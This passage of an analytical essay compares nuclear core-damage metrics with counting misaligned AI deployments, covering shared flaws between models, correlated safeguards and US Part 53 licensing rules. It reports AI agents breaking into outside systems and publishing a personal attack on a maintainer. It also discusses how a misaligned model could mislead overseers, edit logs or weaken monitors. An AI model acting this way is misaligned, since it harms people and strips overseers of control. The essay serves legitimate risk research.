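Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. They name the agent's scaffold, OpenClaw, but not the model, so their description isn't enough to add the model to a list of misaligned models.

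The sample also favours developers that don't look for incidents, and even those that do may take months to find them. In its June system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and rated the alignment risk "very low". By September, the model was an outlier among the company's models for biased reasoning and recklessness. A count published on 1 July 2026 would have included none of the break-ins, although Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January and OpenAI's agents had been getting online since May.

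## Where does the comparison with core damage hold, and where does it fail?

Careful assessors could find anything from one to 17 misaligned models in the five cases of 2025 and 2026. Nuclear analysts have a fixed threshold for core damage and rarely disagree that much about what to count. But an agreed criterion is only one of the features that make core damage useful:

| Feature | Core damage | Misaligned deployment |
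|---|---|---|
| Agreed criterion | A temperature limit for the fuel cladding | None yet |
| Exposure unit | The reactor-year | Releases or models used internally, plus a yearly rate for modified versions |
| Position in the chain | After cooling fails, before containment does | After testing fails, before monitoring and other safeguards do |
| Link to harm | An upper bound on a neighbour's chance of death | No upper bound below 1 |
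| Independence | Mostly separate events, unless reactors share a site or a flaw | Copies share every flaw, and successors may share some |
| Visibility | Obvious within days | May stay hidden for months or for good |

### What the two events have in common

Core damage and the deployment of a misaligned model are most alike in their position in the chain of events. Both usually happen before most of the harm, so people still have time to act. Operators can restore cooling to a damaged core, and a developer can withdraw a misaligned model, as OpenAI did within days with its flattering GPT-4o update.

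Both events also have many possible causes. Fires, floods and broken pipes can damage a core, and badly chosen rewards, poisoned data and careless fine-tuning can lead to the deployment of a misaligned model. An analyst can therefore study what follows either event without knowing every way it could come about. Misaligned deployment covers less of the total risk, though. A large release from a reactor nearly always involves core damage, but people could cause a catastrophe with an AI model that does exactly what they ask.

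In both fields, analysts can separately study the safeguards that act after core damage or the deployment of a misaligned model. Nuclear analysts use Level 2 to estimate how well the containment holds. AI analysts could similarly estimate how often monitoring, access limits and human intervention stop a misaligned model, and use the result to estimate *P*, the chance that a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe.

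The final harm is also very hard to observe in both fields. The Breakthrough Institute (2022), a research centre that promotes advanced reactors, points out that nobody could check the NRC's cancer objective by counting deaths. About 156 in every 100,000 Americans died of cancer in 2018, and 0.1% of that is 0.16 deaths. The statistical uncertainty in cancer death rates is generally about 4 deaths per 100,000, 25 times as much. The NRC spent $1.5 million planning a study of cancer near nuclear sites, then cancelled it because an $8 million pilot was unlikely to answer the basic questions.

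### Three damaged cores from one tsunami

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three of its six reactors had been running, and all three cores melted within days. The accidents also made each other worse, as when a hydrogen explosion at the first reactor damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to help the others.

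Suppose each of three reactors has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year. The expected number of damaged cores is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, whether or not the reactors are independent. But if they are independent, the chance of damage to all three cores in the same year is 10⁻¹². If the only threat is a flood that would damage all three, that chance is 10⁻⁴, or 100 million times higher.

Dependence also affects how much people can learn from experience. The world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores, which is one core per 2,900 reactor-years but one accident per 4,800. Treating the five cores as independent would give a standard error of about 45% of the estimated rate, while counting three accidents gives about 58%. US regulators now expect more attention to such links. K&L Gates' *Navigating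 Nuclear* (2026) says that risk assessments under Part 53, a new set of US licensing rules, should cover effects involving several reactor modules.

Copies of an AI model are much more alike than reactors on the same site, because they have identical weights. Counting each model once, however many copies run, avoids treating the copies as separate trials. But counting this way doesn't make different models independent. Developers reuse data and training methods, and use current models to generate data for new ones. All eight models in Anthropic's re-creation of its break-ins took severely harmful actions in some runs. They may have inherited a common flaw, or the scenario may lead any model to act this way.

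Nuclear analysts have a simple method for equipment that can fail together, called the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability *q*, and a share β of those failures has a cause that disables both. Then

chance that both fail ≈ β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]²

The same formula could describe two successive AI models. If each has a 5% chance of being misaligned and β is 20%, the chance that both are misaligned is about 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. For three successive models, the exponent becomes three, and the chance that all are misaligned is about 1.0%, or 80 times the 0.0125% for independent models. Nobody has measured β for AI models, so the 20% is only an illustration.

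Shared flaws also make a clean record less reassuring. Twenty releases with no misaligned model put the true rate below about 14% only if the releases are independent. If they come from five families, and models in the same family are all aligned or all misaligned, there are only five independent trials and the upper limit rises to 45%.

These links don't change *F*, the expected number of misaligned deployments per year, but they may change *P*. Developers often use one model to monitor another, and a monitor may miss a flaw that it shares with the model it checks. An analyst who estimates *P* for a single misaligned model surrounded by aligned ones could therefore underestimate the danger of having several misaligned models at once.

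### Safeguards that a model can influence

A damaged core can break its own containment by producing explosive hydrogen, raising the pressure with steam, or melting into the concrete floor. Nuclear barriers are therefore not fully independent of the core, but analysts can calculate these forces and compare them with the strength of the building. The core does not look for the weakest wall or adapt to operators' plans.

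A misaligned model could mislead the employees who oversee it, edit logs, or weaken monitoring software that it helped to write. It could also weaken a safeguard without meaning to. For example, Mythos 5's written reasoning would have led a monitor to miss nearly all of its actions in the Claude break-ins.

This matters because the usual calculation multiplies the failure probabilities of the safeguards. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model can defeat all three:

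0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The chance that nothing stops the model is now 5.1%, about 50 times higher than before. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce it only to 5.0%, although it would cut the chance tenfold if all four were independent. A safeguard that the model can't reach, such as people checking records on a separate system, would be a better addition.

US reactor rules favour this kind of separation. Part 53, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines defence in depth as including "two or more independent and redundant layers of defense". Three AI monitors built on the same model would not be independent in this sense, particularly if the model they watch can edit their code.

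The nearest nuclear equivalent of a misaligned model is a saboteur who works at the plant, and regulators treat sabotage separately from accidents. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes the security rules that accompany Part 53, which base cyberattack protection partly on how much damage an attack could do and physical protection partly on whether attackers could reach the equipment they would need to disable. These rules seem like better precedents than core damage for a model that resists control.

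How much this weakens the comparison depends on what models can do. METR's collection of 44 incidents contains none in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors. For models like those, multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities may still be a fair approximation if they are separate. The approximation will get worse if models become better at evading or weakening oversight.

Misaligned deployments are also harder to notice than core damage. At Three Mile Island, people knew within days that the core was badly damaged, though it took years to find out how much had melted. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may also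 teach it to deceive better, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones. The number of known misaligned deployments could then fall while the true number rose.

### Reactors without a core to damage

Core damage is a surrogate end state suited to one kind of reactor. The usual criterion assumes solid fuel in metal tubes that overheat when they lose their cooling water. In many molten salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in liquid salt, so it is already molten in normal operation. There are no tubes whose temperature an analyst could check, and an accident might instead start with a leak of radioactive salt or gas. The NRC acknowledges that it may not be possible to define core damage meaningfully for such reactors.

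Some other designs use fuel made of tiny particles, each with its own protective coating. Damage to this fuel can be measured by how many coatings fail, with no obvious point at which the whole core counts as damaged.

Even for reactors where core damage is a meaningful end state, the old limits on its frequency may not be appropriate. White traces their derivation to a reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts and a large release that bypasses the containment. A microreactor might produce 5 megawatts. If the amount of radioactive material is proportional to power, the microreactor would contain about 1/500 as much, so the same core damage frequency would mean far less risk to people nearby.

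NRC staff considered these problems while drafting Part 53. They explained in *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics* that surrogates would have to be specific to each design or technology, because some reactors lack a solid core or a traditional containment. They proposed putting the health objectives themselves into the rule and letting applicants develop surrogates to show that their designs met those objectives.

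All four commissioners opposed making the health objectives a requirement. In March 2024, they told the staff to instead require a "comprehensive plant risk metric" that approximates the total risk from the facility. The NRC announced the final rule in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. The rule is optional, so companies can still apply under the older rules. The relevant clause, in eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires risk metrics that the NRC finds acceptable and that "provide an appropriate level of safety".

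Applicants can still use the health objectives, use core damage frequency where it makes sense, or propose something else. In August 2026 the NRC issued a draft guide on how to do this, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and invited comments until 21 September.

### Frequency-consequence targets

One established alternative comes from the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry effort with support from the US Department of Energy. The NRC endorsed its method in 2020 for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and Morgan Lewis says the approach "lies at the heart of Part 53". Analysts estimate how often each type of accident would happen and what radiation dose a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. They then compare each result with a frequency-consequence target, a line on a chart that allows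 smaller doses for more frequent accidents. Three points on the line are:

| Accidents per plant-year | Target dose | Frequency × dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 rem | 0.01 rem a year |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 rem | 0.0025 rem a year |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 rem | 0.0004 rem a year |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. The last column falls because the target is stricter for rare accidents with severe consequences. It would be constant if the target treated all expected doses equally. The method also compares the total risk from all accidents with the health objectives, since many accidents that each meet the target could together pose too much risk. The unit is the plant-year, which lets analysts treat an accident involving several reactors as one event.

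This method works for different kinds of reactor because a dose means the same thing whatever fuel it came from. But analysts have to follow each accident all the way to the dose instead of stopping at core damage. Tested models of how radioactive material spreads make this possible. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework similarly combines likelihood with severity for AI, but assessors who use it must estimate the later steps with much less evidence.

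Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the new flexibility because the rule introduces comprehensive risk metrics without a clear baseline. It predicts that most applicants will fall back on established benchmarks. One commenter told the NRC that it was unrealistic to expect an applicant to invent a metric and get it approved in a single application, given how long the existing ones had taken.

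A count of misaligned deployments also depends on how the technology currently works. Companies train a model, test it and then release it with fixed weights, so assessing it on the day of release makes sense. If future models kept learning while people used them, that assessment could soon be out of date. A rogue deployment, METR's term for agents running without permission, would still be recognisable with such models.

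### Warnings against the comparison

The "Beware the analogy" section of the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion among experts, including people from the nuclear and aviation industries, at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. Participants thought it would be difficult to set risk thresholds for frontier AI as precise as those in these industries, because the systems are new, change constantly and have many uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

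That reply is somewhat persuasive. When the NRC's advisers proposed a limit of 10⁻⁴ in 1980, American power reactors had run for only some hundreds of reactor-years, far too few to confirm such a low frequency. But analysts could break a reactor down into pumps, valves and pipes, many of which had failure records from other industries. AI analysts can't yet break a model down into parts with known failure rates.

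The nuclear thresholds are also less strict than people sometimes assume. White explains that such figures have informed the NRC's decisions without being formal requirements, although Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the agency requires operators to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴. Behrens and Özcan recommend learning from several industries because none resembles AI in all its key features.

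Jackson and colleagues object that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption fits AI systems poorly, because people use them in open-ended settings and they can fail in ways that mask their own errors. A surrogate avoids part of this problem, since an analyst can count a misaligned model without having predicted how it would become misaligned. It doesn't help if the failure is also hidden from the analyst.

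The engineer writing for MIRI goes further and argues that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans. Refineries have years of records and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. But the article is about risk assessment in general and doesn't specifically reject the comparison with core damage.

The engineer also ranks ways to reduce the risk despite this uncertainty, starting from a 5–10% chance of human extinction, the median in a survey of AI experts. The engineer very roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. These factors are one person's guesses, but they are enough to rank the two options. Even if the ban reduced the risk by a factor of 100, both measures together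 would leave a risk of at least 50 in a million, compared with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set himself for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

A rough count of misaligned deployments could be useful in the same way. Suppose one training method is estimated to lead to ten times as many as another, and each estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction. In the worst case, the true ratio is 10/9, so the ranking is still correct.

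However, ranking options by *F* is only reliable if the options leave *P* roughly unchanged. Suppose a developer expects 0.4 misaligned deployments a year and can fund either better tests, which would halve that number, or better monitoring, which would cut *P* to a quarter. A ranking by *F* would put the tests first, even though monitoring would leave only half as much risk. Nuclear regulators reduce this problem by using large early release frequency alongside core damage frequency, but AI has no comparable second measure yet.
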